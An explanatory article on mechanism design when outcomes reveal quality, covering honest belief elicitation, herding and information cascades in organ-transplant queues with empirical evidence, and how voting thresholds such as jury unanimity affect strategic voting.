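# Mechanism design with learning: eliciting honest beliefs when the outcome also reveals the object's quality

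## The planner's problem and what each outcome reveals

Mechanism design is the branch of economics and game theory that studies how to set the rules for a group decision when the participants know things the decision-maker doesn't and act in their own interest. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, in *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), dates the field to two papers by Leonid Hurwicz, from 1960 and 1972. Many textbook cases concern private tastes, such as what a bidder would pay for a painting. Cases about quality are harder. A health authority wants to know whether a vaccine is safe, or a transplant service whether a kidney will work. Each person consulted has some evidence about the answer, which is the same for everyone, and the group's members learn something about it from whatever the group does. People who foresee this may have reasons not to say what they think.

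### A running example

An object is good with probability 0.55 and bad otherwise. Several people might receive it. Each has a private clue about its quality, and the clue is right 70% of the time, whether the object is good or bad. Whoever receives the object gains 1 if it is good and loses 1 if it is bad. Everyone else gets 0.

Kang, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Counterbalancing Learning and Strategic Incentives in Allocation Markets*, built this model to study donated organs, where each patient's physician may judge the same organ differently. Lentine, Smith and colleagues, in *OPTN/SRTR 2024 Annual Data Report*, found that 29.3% of the kidneys that US surgeons recovered from deceased donors for transplant in 2024 were not transplanted. The model also works for probabilities other than 0.55 and 0.7, which are just convenient values.

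Bayes' rule says how far one clue should move a belief. For someone whose clue points to "good":

$$P(\text{good}\mid\text{good clue})=\frac{0.55\times0.7}{0.55\times0.7+0.45\times0.3}=\frac{0.385}{0.52}\approx0.74$$

With a bad clue the same calculation gives 0.165/0.48, or about 0.34. Taking the object is therefore worth 0.74 − 0.26 = 0.48 on average after a good clue and −0.31 after a bad one. Someone deciding alone would follow the clue and be right 70% of the time.

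Odds are often quicker to work with. A good clue is 7/3 times as probable if the object is good as if it is bad, so it multiplies the odds that the object is good by 7/3, its likelihood ratio. A bad clue multiplies them by 3/7. One good clue and one bad clue therefore cancel, and the belief returns to 0.55. Two bad clues lower it to 0.18.

Suppose one decision-maker could read everybody's clue. With these values and an odd number of clues, the best rule is to hand over the object exactly when most of the clues are good. This rule gives the right decision with probability 0.78 for three clues, 0.92 for eleven, 0.98 for twenty-five and 0.999 for fifty-one.

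Asking more people, say fifty, helps only if they want to answer honestly. Suppose the decision-maker asks twenty-five people and, if most of them say "good", gives the object to one of those who did, chosen at random. A person with a bad clue who says "good" will get the object only if at least twelve others said so too. In that case, if the others are honest, the object is good with probability 0.93, whatever her own clue suggested. So she says "good", as does everyone else, and the answers become worthless. Kang and colleagues note that no rules that make honesty worthwhile can match the accuracy of someone who reads all the clues.

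### Terms, and what honesty means

The planner collects reports and makes the decision. An agent is anyone who holds private information and acts in their own interest. The common state, or quality, is the unknown fact that matters to everyone. A signal is an agent's clue about the state, and its precision, *q*, is the probability that it is right. A prior is the probability of a state before some information arrives, and a posterior is the probability afterwards. Correctness is the probability that the planner allocates a good object or withholds a bad one.

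A mechanism is a set of rules, announced in advance, that turns agents' reports into a decision and sometimes payments, called transfers. It is truthful, or incentive-compatible, if each agent does best by reporting honestly when the others do.

Here "does best" means best on average over what the other agents might report, so an agent may regret her honesty once she learns their reports. Suppose three agents vote on the running example's object, and if at least two vote yes, the planner gives it to a random yes-voter. Consider an agent with a bad signal who is deciding whether to vote yes. With probability 0.42, exactly one of the others votes yes, and voting yes would give her a half chance of an object that is good with probability 0.34. With probability 0.23, both others vote yes, and she would have a one-third chance of an object that is good with probability 0.74. Together the two cases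 are worth −0.03 to her, so she honestly votes no. But if she learns afterwards that both others voted yes, she will wish she had voted yes too.

A posterior equilibrium rules out that regret. Bergemann, Bojko and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Mechanism Design*, take the idea from Green and Laffont's work of 1987. Leaving out private tastes, which their version includes, the condition is that for every agent *i*, every set of true signals *s* and every false report $s_i'$,

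$$v_i(x(s),s)+t_i(s)\;\ge\;v_i(x(s_i',s_{-i}),s)+t_i(s_i',s_{-i})$$

where *x* is the decision, $t_i$ the transfer to the agent, $s_{-i}$ the other agents' signals, and $v_i$ the agent's expected payoff in light of all the signals together. The expectation still runs over the state. An agent in a posterior equilibrium can be sorry that the object turned out bad; she just can't be sorry that she was honest, once she knows what the others reported.

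There are endlessly many possible mechanisms, and in most of them people exaggerate, hold back or bluff. The revelation principle makes the search manageable, because any outcome that some mechanism reaches in equilibrium can also be reached by a truthful mechanism. Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, explains this with an imaginary trustworthy mediator. People have settled into an equilibrium under some set of rules, perhaps by lying. If each person instead tells the mediator the truth in confidence, the mediator can work out the message each would have sent and apply the original rules to those messages, which gives the same outcome. Nobody gains by lying to the mediator, because the lie would only make the mediator send a message that this person could have sent under the original rules and chose not to. So if no truthful mechanism achieves a result,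 no mechanism does. The principle doesn't guarantee that people will reach the honest equilibrium, since the same mechanism may have other, worse ones, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences points out.

### Three ways an outcome carries information

**A decision reveals what others reported.** If the planner consults other agents before giving someone the object, getting it is good news about its quality. *Allocating Common-Value Goods* (Sato and Shirakawa, 2025) studies a planner who wants as many people as possible to take a good, such as a vaccine, and shows how this news gives optimistic agents a reason to understate their beliefs about quality.

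A variant of the running example, with a copy for each of four agents, shows this. To persuade agents with bad signals to accept a copy, the planner gives one to anyone who reports a good signal, and to anyone who reports a bad signal if at least two of the other three report good ones. An agent with a bad signal now expects 0.13, where she would otherwise have refused a copy and got nothing. But an agent with a good signal now does better by lying. An honest report gets her a copy for certain, with an expected value of 0.48. If she reports a bad signal, she gets a copy only when at least two of the others report good signals, but her expected value rises to 0.52.

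**An outcome often reveals the state only if someone tried the option.** *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) lists loans, school and job admissions, healthcare and criminal justice as examples. A judge sees whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if the judge releases the defendant. The same problem arises with donated kidneys. Lentine and colleagues report that 69.5% of the kidneys in the worst band of the standard donor-quality index went unused in 2024, while 63.6% of the kidneys from that band that surgeons transplanted in 2017–2019 were still working five years later. Surgeons presumably took the more promising kidneys, so the unused ones might not have done as well, and nobody will ever see how they would have done.

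An agent can cheat a planner who pays for accuracy, because a withheld object produces no result to check her report against. Suppose the planner consults one agent who cares only about money, adopts the object if she reports "good", and pays her a bonus of 1 if the result matches her report. If she has a bad signal and reports it honestly, the planner withholds the object, no result arrives, and she earns nothing. If she reports "good" instead, she collects the bonus with probability 0.34. Paying her a flat fee between 0.34 and 0.74 when the object is withheld would fix this case, but only because the planner knows exactly which beliefs she might hold.

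The difficulty is general and also affects scoring rules, which set payments based on a forecast and its result. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) points out that a standard scoring rule no longer guarantees honesty, because the planner makes only one decision. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) notes that when there are several options, the usual way of scoring forecasts doesn't work for the options the planner rejects, because their results are never observed.

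Suppose copies of an object, all of the same quality, go to agents one after another, and everyone sees how each copy turns out. Each decision and its result then affect what happens later. An agent with a good signal can take a copy now, which is worth 0.48, or claim a bad signal, let somebody else go first, and take a copy only if theirs proves good. Waiting is worth 0.74 if somebody else does go first and she loses nothing by the delay. If everyone reasons this way, nobody goes first and nobody learns the quality. Sato and Shirakawa point to earlier work by Kremer and colleagues and by Che and Hörner on the underlying problem, which is that people deciding for themselves ignore what their experiment would teach others.

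Later agents also learn from earlier agents' choices, even without seeing the results. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, survey how people who watch others choose come to act alike. This can end in a cascade, where people rationally ignore their own signals and make the same choice one after another. Doval and Skreta (2018), in *Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment*, analyse a planner who can commit to today's terms but not tomorrow's. This planner also learns, because an honest report reveals what kind of agent made it, and will use that knowledge to set the next terms. A buyer who admits to valuing a product highly can expect a higher price next time, so she has reason to hide it now.

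### What the planner has to settle first

The planner needs to know what the agents want before comparing designs. In the running example, an agent wants the object if it is good and not if it is bad. This is close to what the planner wants, but honesty is still fragile. The problem is worse when agents profit from the decision itself. A recipient who earns a commission of 0.4 for accepting will want the object even after a bad signal, because the commission exceeds her expected loss of 0.31. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) studies experts who would distort their forecasts to get the decision they prefer.

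The planner also has to know whether payments are possible, and in which direction. Public bodies can't usually sell organs or pay people to take them, but they can impose burdens such as waiting time, which Sato and Shirakawa treat as one-way payments from agents. In their model, a planner who can also pay agents can always allocate the good and still break even on average. Without any payments, the best mechanism turns some agents away.

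Payments can achieve more if the planner eventually sees the result. Bergemann and colleagues construct a case, with private tastes as well as private signals, in which no payments based on reports alone can lead to the efficient decision in posterior equilibrium. If the planner later observes the true state and can base payments on it, truthful reporting becomes a posterior equilibrium. In advertising auctions, clicks provide this kind of data. But this requires information to arrive whichever decision the planner makes. A planner who sees results only after a "yes" can't rely on this approach, and should decide early whether it is acceptable to try the object occasionally when the evidence is against it.

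A mechanism that works when agents act once can fail when they act repeatedly. Doval and Smolin's *Calibrated Mechanism Design* (2025) gives an example in which a seller knows whether demand is low or high, and a buyer knows only that each is equally likely. The buyer values the good at 1 with probability 2/3 when demand is high and 1/3 when it is low, and otherwise values it at 1/2. The seller gives the good away when demand is low and charges 3/2 when it is high. A buyer who values the good at 1 puts the chance of high demand at 2/3 and expects to pay 1. One who values it at 1/2 puts the chance at 1/3 and expects to pay 1/2. Either is just willing to take part, so the seller collects the buyer's full value on average. This works only once, because a buyer who has paid 3/2 knows that demand is high and never comes back, while one who has paid nothing returns for more free goods. Doval and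 Smolin conclude that the more a fixed mechanism relies on what only the planner knows, the more of that information agents learn through repeated use, and the harder it becomes to keep them honest and willing to take part.

The remaining question is whether agents see one another's choices before making their own. Myerson's mediator hears everyone in confidence. Häfner, Pycia and Zeng (2025), in *Mechanism Design with Information Leakage*, point out that the revelation principle assumes the planner controls who observes what, and that planners often lack this control. For example, bidders in online auctions can eavesdrop, and fast traders see slower traders' orders. In an example from Myerson, a seller values an object at 0 or 80, a buyer values it at 100 or 20, and a mediator sets the chance of a sale and the price from their reports. Under the best symmetric truthful plan, a seller who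 values the object at 0 expects 33.33 whether he is honest or claims to value it at 80. If he first overhears that the buyer reported 100, he expects 50 from honesty and 66.67 from the lie.

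## Offering the object to one person at a time

The most common way to allocate a scarce object of doubtful quality is a queue. The planner offers the object to each person in order until someone accepts, so anyone who receives an offer knows that everyone ahead of her refused. Organ allocation services in the US and the UK work roughly like this. So do many informal markets, such as housing, where buyers wonder what is wrong with a house that has been for sale for a year.

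### Two refusals decide the matter

Take the running example again, with its prior of 0.55 and signals of precision 0.7. The queue can be as long as you like.

The first agent has only her own signal to go on, so she follows it.

The second agent gets an offer only if the first refused, so she knows that the first signal was bad. If her own signal is good, the two cancel and her belief that the object is good returns to 0.55, which is just enough for her to accept. If her signal is bad, her belief is 0.18 and she refuses.

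The third agent knows that the first two agents had bad signals. If her own signal is good, it cancels only one of them, and she puts the probability that the object is good at 0.34. If it is bad, she puts it at 0.09. She refuses either way. The fourth agent can work this out, so she learns nothing from the third refusal and faces the same problem. She and everyone after her also refuse. If the third through twelfth agents all had good signals, the probability of a good object given all twelve signals would be 0.999. The planner would still discard it.

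The queue loses a good object only when the first two signals are both bad, which happens 9% of the time (0.3²). It places a bad object unless both signals are bad, so somebody accepts a bad object 51% of the time (1 − 0.7²). Correctness is therefore

$$0.55\times0.91+0.45\times0.49=0.721.$$

One agent deciding alone is right 70% of the time, and the rest of the queue raises this to about 72%. Three agents who pooled their signals would be right 78% of the time.

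Kang and colleagues solve the general case, with prior μ and precision *q*. The same reasoning gives four possibilities, depending on how the prior compares with the signals.

| Prior | Whose signal matters | Correctness | Example with *q* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above *q* | Nobody's: the first agent always accepts | μ | 0.80 at μ = 0.8 |
| From 1/2 to *q* | The first two agents' | 2μ*q*(1−*q*) + *q*² | 0.721 at μ = 0.55 |
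| From 1−*q* to 1/2 | The first agent's | *q* | 0.70 at μ = 0.4 |
| Below 1−*q* | Nobody's: everyone refuses | 1−μ | 0.80 at μ = 0.2 |

In the third row, even a good signal only brings the second agent's belief back to the prior, which is below one half, so she refuses whatever her signal. At most two agents determine the outcome, and the formulas do not depend on the length of the queue. Kang and colleagues add that if agents start from different priors, more of them can affect the outcome, but still only a limited number at the front of the queue.

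### What a cascade needs

Two papers from 1992 introduced the theory of information cascades, one by Abhijit Banerjee and the other by Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch. In the standard version, people decide in turn whether to adopt something that everyone can have, so either acceptances or refusals can cascade. In a queue for a single object, only refusals can cascade, because the first acceptance ends the process.

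The outcome depends on agents acting in sequence and seeing what others chose, but not why. It also depends on choices conveying less than the signals behind them, since a "no" could reflect mild or serious doubt. If agents could pass on their signals, the third and fourth agents in the example would each know as much as the planner could hope for at that point.

A cascade also requires signals of limited strength. After two refusals in the running example, a third agent would follow a good signal only if its precision were above about 0.82. If an expert with precision 0.82 were third and also refused, the fourth agent would need a precision above 0.95 to follow a good signal. De Mel, Munshi and colleagues (2020) note in *Herding in Quality Assessment* that if signals can be arbitrarily strong, nobody ever ignores her own completely, so a cascade can't occur. Information still gets lost,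 because later agents can't recover earlier agents' signals from their yes-or-no choices. They call this milder problem herding and reserve "cascade" for the case where people ignore their signals completely. With only two possible signals, herding and cascades coincide.

Finally, the example assumes that everyone wants the same thing. If people sometimes refuse for private reasons, such as a poor tissue match, a refusal is weaker evidence about quality, and it is strongest from someone who had every reason to accept. Zhang (2009), in *The Sound of Silence*, found that about 11% of patients at the top of a kidney queue had a perfect tissue match with the donor, compared with 0.35% of all patients, so a refusal by the first patient was especially strong evidence of a bad kidney. Patients in the next dozen places almost always refused, probably because they could wait for an ideal kidney, so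 their refusals were weak evidence.

### Evidence from organ waiting lists

Organ services record every refusal, so their data are useful for studying herding. But acceptance rates can fall along the queue even when no agent copies another. Suppose every agent in the running example ignored the others and followed her own signal. The first would accept 52% of the time. Objects that reach the second agent have already been refused once, so more of them are bad, and she would accept 44% of the time. The third would accept 37% of the time and the fourth 34%, and the rate would level off near 30%, which is how often a bad object produces a good signal. If agents instead learn from earlier refusals, the rates are 52%, 44% and then zero.

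Refusals in real organ queues can have other explanations. Doctors may all see a defect that is missing from the researchers' data. Patients lower on the list may be a worse match, and the organ deteriorates as time passes.

Zhang studied 9,384 decisions by 338 patients in a Texas region on 275 kidneys, all of which were eventually accepted. The kidneys included 58 pairs, each from a single donor, with identical clinical measures and the same pool of eligible patients. On average, the kidney in each pair that was accepted sooner was accepted at position 30, and the other at position 45. This is what one would expect if a chance refusal early on can lead later patients to refuse too. But Zhang sorted the pairs by which kidney was accepted first, so luck alone would produce some of the gap.

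A further test compared two explanations. In one model, patients all know something about the kidney that the researcher doesn't. In the other, each has a private signal and draws conclusions from earlier refusals. The second model fitted the data significantly better, although the result depends on the assumed shape of the distributions. To account for poor matches, Zhang controlled for tissue type and for how long the kidney had been on ice, and used the fact that the same patient had different positions in the queue for different kidneys.

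De Mel and colleagues object that such controls are always imperfect. They instead compare transplant centres at the same position in the queue. They used records of every liver and kidney from deceased donors offered in the UK between 2006 and 2015, and relied on some centres being better than others at judging organs. They estimated each centre's skill from its decisions when it was first in line and had nobody to copy. A skilled centre refuses more often than others when most organs are poor, and less often when most are good.

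They then looked at centres in second place. When a skilled centre refuses an organ, the organ is more likely to be bad. If the next centre relies on its own judgement, it will detect this more reliably the more skilled it is. If centres herd, a less skilled centre will ignore its own judgement and always refuse, which can make it more likely to refuse than a skilled one. For centres in third place, they asked whether the second centre's skill mattered as much as the first's. It should if both used their own judgement, but it should matter less if the second merely copied the first's refusal, because copying does not screen the organ.

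Both tests detected herding. They are more convincing than a decline in acceptances alone, because a centre's place in the queue depends on its patients' priority, not on its skill. The estimates of how common herding is depend more on a model with only two kinds of organ and two kinds of signal. In that model, centres ignored their own signals in 42% of liver decisions and 32% of kidney decisions.

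The evidence for lungs is less direct. In *Social Learning in Lung Transplant Decision*, Doval, Echenique and colleagues (2024) examined 32,786 offers of lungs from 548 donors, made by one large US organ procurement organisation in 2019 and 2020. Patients and their doctors first gave a provisional answer within an hour, and more than 95% said yes. They made the final decision later, once they knew their place in the queue. After controls for the factors that determine the order and for many features of donor and patient, each further place down the queue lowered the odds of final acceptance by about 5% but made no detectable difference to the provisional answer.

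That contrast fits the idea that patients react to the news of earlier refusals. But provisional answers mostly reflect whether a patient and surgical team are available, so they are a weak check. The controls also don't rule out defects that doctors could see and the researchers couldn't. Doval and colleagues also estimate a model of the queue, but the model assumes that patients learn from refusals.

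### How much herding costs

The model is more useful for estimating how much harm herding does. In it, a lung has a 0.38 chance of being high quality before anyone examines it, and a patient's signal has a precision of 0.85. Doval and colleagues simulated the queue under three assumptions about what patients know. In the table, correctness is the share of donors whose high-quality lungs went to a recipient or whose low-quality lungs did not. It is the sum of two figures they report.

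| What each patient knows | Lungs placed | Correctness | Average benefit per recipient | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own signal and earlier refusals | 47% | 77% | 2.52 | 620 |
| Own signal only | 84% | 55% | 1.83 | 799 |
| Own signal and all earlier patients' signals | 49% | 91% | 2.71 | 692 |

In the simulation, about 41 of every 100 donors had high-quality lungs. When patients herded, they turned down 8 of these. Most of the lungs that nobody took were of low quality. When patients ignored earlier refusals, they accepted almost all the high-quality lungs and most of the low-quality ones.

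In the running example, if ten agents in a row each follow their own signal, one of them will accept a bad object 97% of the time, and correctness falls to 0.56. Learning from earlier refusals guards against this, but it also leads agents to refuse some good objects. Even the low-quality lungs were medically usable, however, and the total benefit was highest when patients ignored the refusals, because many more of them got a transplant. A planner who hides earlier choices has to decide whether correctness or total benefit matters.

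Sharing the signals themselves also worked best in Zhang's kidney simulations. When signals were shared, 97% of patients' decisions matched those they would have made if they knew the kidney's true quality, against 89% when they saw only refusals and 88% when they learned nothing from others. Patients who saw only refusals wrongly refused in 10% of all decisions and wrongly accepted in under 1%.

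In the UK, herding seems to do less damage. De Mel and colleagues found that it raised the discard rate only a little above the level that shared signals would produce. Skilled centres often broke from the herd when their own signal was good, and the transplant service cut the sequences of offers short. In a later version of the work, *Herding with Heterogeneous Ability*, De Mel, Munshi and colleagues (2021) warn that the losses might well be substantial in countries such as the US, which organise transplants differently. In a summary of the project, De Mel and colleagues estimate that giving every UK centre a statistical index of organ quality would cut discards substantially and improve the choice of organs.

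### Unused organs

The share of deceased donors' kidneys that go unused in the US has risen for years. It was more than 10% in the 2000s according to Zhang, over 21.2% in 2020 according to a figure Kang and colleagues cite, and 29.3% in 2024 according to Lentine and colleagues. In the UK, 22% of kidneys and 40% of livers went unused, according to De Mel and colleagues' 2020 paper. Among the US lung donors in Doval and colleagues' data, 47% had lungs that every patient refused. Surgeons don't remove lungs that nobody has accepted, so discard figures don't include them.

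Even kidneys that find a recipient can take a long time to place. *Organ Allocation and Transplantation* (Ashlagi and Roth, 2026) reports that, among kidneys transplanted in 2024, the median number of offers per donor was 6 for the best fifth and 181 for the worst band.

Herding can't explain all of this. US regulators judge transplant centres largely by how many of their patients and transplanted organs survive the first year, which gives centres a reason to avoid risky kidneys. A patient near the front of the list can refuse a mediocre kidney, keep her priority and wait for a better one. The kidney also deteriorates during the time each refusal takes. These causes can contribute to a cascade too, because the next patient may read a refusal as a judgement on the organ when it had another reason.

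It would help to know how many refusals were mistakes. Renal Interventions' *Most kidneys declined by patients for donor-related reasons later found viable* describes a study in which the overwhelming majority of kidneys transplanted after earlier refusals over donor or organ quality proved viable. But the study covers only refused kidneys that someone later judged good enough to use.

### Signs of a cascade

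A planner who suspects a cascade should first count how many separate decisions produced the refusals. Ashlagi and Roth cite research that traced about 38 million refused offers in the US in 2022 and 2023 to about 881,000 decisions by transplant centres, or roughly 43 patients per decision. At that rate, a kidney with a hundred refusals may have been the subject of only two or three decisions.

A planner can next check how far acceptance falls. If people use their own signals, the acceptance rate should level off at the rate at which bad objects get favourable assessments. The planner can estimate that rate by asking some people for an assessment before they learn their position. Acceptance well below it, among people who would otherwise have wanted the object, suggests that they are disregarding their own signals. Very different outcomes for near-identical objects also suggest this, provided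 the difference is larger than chance would produce.

Comparing good and poor judges is another way to detect a cascade. In a cascade, good judges far down the queue refuse the object about as often as poor ones, and their refusals no longer predict its quality.

The reasons for refusal matter too. According to Ashlagi and Roth, when a centre refuses an organ for several patients at once, the reason usually concerns the organ, whereas refusals for a single patient tend to concern that patient. After just a few refusals of the first kind, even before surgeons recover the organ, the risk that nobody will use it is much higher. This could be because the organ has a real defect. But if acceptances also drop after refusals that had nothing to do with the organ, later patients are probably reading too much into their place in the queue. In the UK, once five centres have declined an organ, the transplant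 service can make a kind of group offer, offering it simultaneously to all centres that have signed up for its fast track.

An experiment would give stronger evidence than any of these signs. Doval and colleagues note that transplant researchers have called for a randomised trial in which some centres would not know their patients' positions. If those centres accepted more organs of the same measured quality than the others, position itself would be the cause of the difference.

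## Choosing the voting threshold for a group decision

A planner can prevent a cascade by having everyone vote at once, since nobody can then copy an earlier refusal. Voting suits decisions that apply to a whole group, such as whether a hospital adopts a new procedure or a jury convicts a defendant. Suppose that every member of a committee gains 1 if it adopts a good object and loses 1 if it adopts a bad one, while rejection gives everyone 0. The members want the same thing, don't compete for the object, and differ only in their signals.

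The planner chooses the threshold *k*, the number of "yes" votes needed to adopt the object. Even people with a common aim vote honestly only if the planner picks the right threshold.

### Condorcet's theorem

The classic argument for settling a question of fact by vote is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It assumes that each voter independently picks the right answer with probability *p* and that the majority decides. Condorcet first asked how adding jurors changes the chance of a correct verdict, and then let their number grow without limit (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2026, *Information Comparison of Order Statistics, with Applications to Auctions and Voting*).

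To see why extra jurors help, start with 2*m* + 1 voters and add two more. The newcomers change the outcome only if the margin is a single vote and both of them vote with the minority. If the right answer is one vote behind, they rescue it with probability *p*². If it is one vote ahead, they defeat it with probability (1 − *p*)². Weighting each case by its probability, the net gain in accuracy is

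$$\binom{2m+1}{m}\,p^{m+1}(1-p)^{m+1}(2p-1),$$

which is positive exactly when *p* is above one half. The probability of a correct majority then rises towards 1 as the group grows. If *p* is below one half, it falls towards 0.

Condorcet assumed that people vote according to their own signals. In *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, Austen-Smith and Banks (1996) found that honest voting by everyone need not be an equilibrium, even when all voters share the same aim.

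### Why voters reason as if pivotal

A voter is pivotal if her vote changes the decision, given how the others vote. Her vote matters only when she is pivotal, so she should choose it assuming that she is, however unlikely that may be. From this assumption, she can infer something about the others' votes, and therefore about their signals.

With three voters, a prior of 0.5 and signals that are each correct with probability 0.7, honest voting is an equilibrium under majority rule. A voter is pivotal when the other two disagree. If they are honest, their signals then cancel, so she follows her own. The group decides correctly with probability 0.78.

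Suppose a cautious planner requires all three voters to say "yes". A voter is pivotal only if both of the others say "yes", meaning both have good signals. If her own signal is bad, it cancels one of theirs, and she puts the probability that the object is good at 0.7, so she votes "yes" anyway. Timothy Feddersen, a political economist, describes the same reasoning for a juror in Kellogg Insight's *Judging the Jury Vote*: "If my vote is pivotal it is because everyone else has voted to convict."

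The same reasoning gives the general condition. With *n* voters and a threshold of *k*, a pivotal voter knows that exactly *k* − 1 of the others have good signals. If hers is good too, the committee holds *k* good signals and she must want to adopt. If hers is bad, it holds *k* − 1 and she must want to reject. Each good signal multiplies the odds by *q*/(1 − *q*) and each bad one divides them by the same amount, so honest voting is an equilibrium when

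$$\frac{\mu}{1-\mu}\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{2(k-1)-n}\le 1\le\frac{\mu}{1-\mu}\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{2k-n}.$$

In words, the threshold must be the number of good signals at which a fully informed planner would switch to "yes". Solving for *k* gives

$$k=\left\lceil\frac12\left(n+\frac{\ln\frac{1-\mu}{\mu}}{\ln\frac{q}{1-q}}\right)\right\rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. (If the expression is already a whole number, the next one up works as well.)

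In the running example, where the prior is 0.55, the right threshold is 2 votes out of 3 and 13 out of 25. It is also 2 out of 4, because the slightly favourable prior breaks the tie. A prior of 0.8 lowers the threshold to 1 out of 3 and 5 out of 11. Simple majority is the right threshold for every odd-sized committee as long as the prior lies between 1 − *q* and *q*. At the right threshold, honest voting is also a posterior equilibrium. The committee makes the choice each member would have made if she had seen all the signals, so no member would want to change her vote after seeing them.

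Many committees fear one mistake more than the other. If adopting a bad object does *c* times as much harm as adopting a good one does good, the planner multiplies (1 − μ)/μ by *c* in the formula. A jury that wants to be 90% sure before convicting has *c* = 9. If it has twelve jurors, a prior of 0.5 and signals of precision 0.7, it should convict on at least eight votes. If conviction required all twelve votes, honest voting would be an equilibrium only if convicting an innocent person did at least about 4,800 times as much harm as convicting a guilty one does good.

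### Signals that are better at detecting one state

The formula assumes that signals are equally reliable for good and bad objects. Suppose a good object produces a good signal 80% of the time, while a bad one produces a bad signal 60% of the time. A good signal then doubles the odds that the object is good, and a bad one divides them by three. With three voters and a prior of 0.5, two good signals and one bad one give odds of 4/3, so majority rule still works. With five voters, three good signals and two bad ones give odds of 8/9, so a voter who is pivotal under majority rule wants to reject the object even if her own signal is good.

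The mismatch grows in larger groups, because a fully informed planner would require about 61% of the signals to be good. If everyone voted honestly, majority rule would still serve a large group very well, since about 80% would vote for a good object and 40% for a bad one. But a voter who expects the others to vote honestly would do better to depart from honesty. In work on two-round voting, Han, Schoenebeck and colleagues found that a large class of majority votes has no symmetric equilibrium in which people use their signals without randomising. The known equilibria either involve randomising or give voters different roles, and are usually hard to compute.

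This result depends on everyone having a signal. *Sincere voting in large elections* (Acharya and Meirowitz, 2017) reverses it by adding voters who receive no information. If these voters are willing to vote either way, learning that the vote is tied must leave the odds even, because otherwise they would all prefer the same side. An informed voter's own signal then settles her choice, so she votes honestly.

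### Unanimity

Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, worked out what strategic jurors do when a conviction takes a unanimous vote. Conviction plays the part of adoption here, and guilt the part of good quality. If every juror with a bad signal voted "yes", the others' votes would carry no information and she would go back to trusting her own signal. In the symmetric equilibrium, therefore, jurors with bad signals vote "yes" with some probability σ, just high enough that they don't mind which way they vote. With a prior of 0.5 and equal concern about both mistakes, this means

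$$\left(\frac{q+(1-q)\sigma}{(1-q)+q\sigma}\right)^{n-1}=\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

The left side is the likelihood ratio of *n* − 1 "yes" votes combined, and the right side is that of a single good signal. The other jurors' "yes" votes together therefore provide as much evidence as one good signal, regardless of the number of jurors.

| Voters (*q* = 0.7) | Bad-signal voters who say "yes" | Good objects adopted | Bad objects adopted | Correctness | Correctness at the right threshold |
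|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 31% | 50% | 14% | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| 6 | 65% | 52% | 19% | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| 12 | 82% | 52% | 21% | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| Very many | nearly 100% | 53% | 23% | 0.65 | nearly 1 |

Under unanimity, a committee of twelve honest voters would adopt a bad object about once in two million cases and a good one only 1.4% of the time. Strategic voters adopt far more objects of both kinds. Feddersen and Pesendorfer concluded that requiring a unanimous jury verdict can make both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals likely, and that the chance of convicting an innocent defendant may rise with the size of the jury.

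Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, tested whether people vote this way in a laboratory, using groups of three and six and signals of precision 0.7. Under unanimity, the theory predicts that 31% of subjects in groups of three and 65% in groups of six will vote to convict when their signal points to innocence. The observed rates were about 36% and 48%. Individuals did reason strategically, but those in the larger groups followed their own signals more than the theory predicts.

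If everyone with a guilty signal votes to convict, the observed voting rates imply that three jurors would convict an innocent defendant about 17% of the time and six jurors about 7% of the time. The equilibrium rates instead imply an increase, from 14% to 19%. The experiment supports pivotal reasoning better than it supports the prediction that larger juries convict more innocent people.

Real juries also differ from the model because jurors talk before they vote, and a split jury usually leads to a mistrial, not an acquittal. Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) shows that when either feature is added to the model, honest voting is an equilibrium under general conditions, and unanimity then performs better than any other rule.

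Suppose that in the three-voter example all three must agree to adopt or reject the object, and that any disagreement leads to a mistrial and a fresh committee. If a voter has a bad signal and her two colleagues say "yes", her "no" now sends the question to a new committee instead of rejecting the object. A "yes" would adopt an object that she is only 70% sure is good, while a unanimous committee of honest voters is right 93% of the time, so she votes "no". If her colleagues both say "no", agreeing with them gives the same 93% and avoids the trouble of another committee. Honest voting is an equilibrium as long as convening new committees is little trouble. Reaching a decision takes 2.7 committees on average, or about eight people. A single nine-person committee under majority rule would be right 90% of the time.

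Discussion can help even more. Voters who share an aim and a standard of proof have no reason to hide their signals from one another. Once they have pooled their signals, they all want the same decision, so any threshold will do. This stops working if their standards differ. A juror who wants 95% certainty, sitting with others who are satisfied with 80%, has reason to play down the evidence of guilt.

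### What a common aim guarantees

Andrew McLennan showed in 1998 that strategic voting isn't the cause of unanimity's poor results. Some combination of strategies gives the voters the highest expected payoff. Because all the voters receive the same payoff, anyone who gained by departing from this combination would raise everyone's payoff, which is impossible if it is already the best. The best combination is therefore an equilibrium, and it does at least as well as honest voting. Wherever Condorcet's conclusion holds for honest voters, some equilibrium among strategic voters is at least as accurate.

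The voting threshold limits how accurate a group can be, even with ideal voters. With three voters under unanimity, the group decides correctly with probability 0.66 if everyone votes honestly and 0.68 in the symmetric equilibrium. The best equilibrium reaches 0.70, for example when one member always votes "yes" and the other two vote honestly. That matches one person deciding alone, whereas majority rule would give 0.78.

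McLennan's argument also doesn't cover how voters would find the good equilibrium. The three members would have to agree on which of them ignores her signal. Bad equilibria exist too. If everyone always votes "no" under majority rule, nobody is ever pivotal, so nobody has a reason to change. Setting the threshold correctly spares voters most of this difficulty, because each can simply vote according to her own signal.

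### When signals vary in strength

Signals usually vary in strength, and each voter says "yes" when hers is above some cutoff. Di Tillio and colleagues point out that a proposal needing *k* votes then passes exactly when the *k*-th highest signal is above the cutoff. The committee decides as if it had seen only this pivotal voter's signal, so the planner can compare thresholds by how informative that signal is under each.

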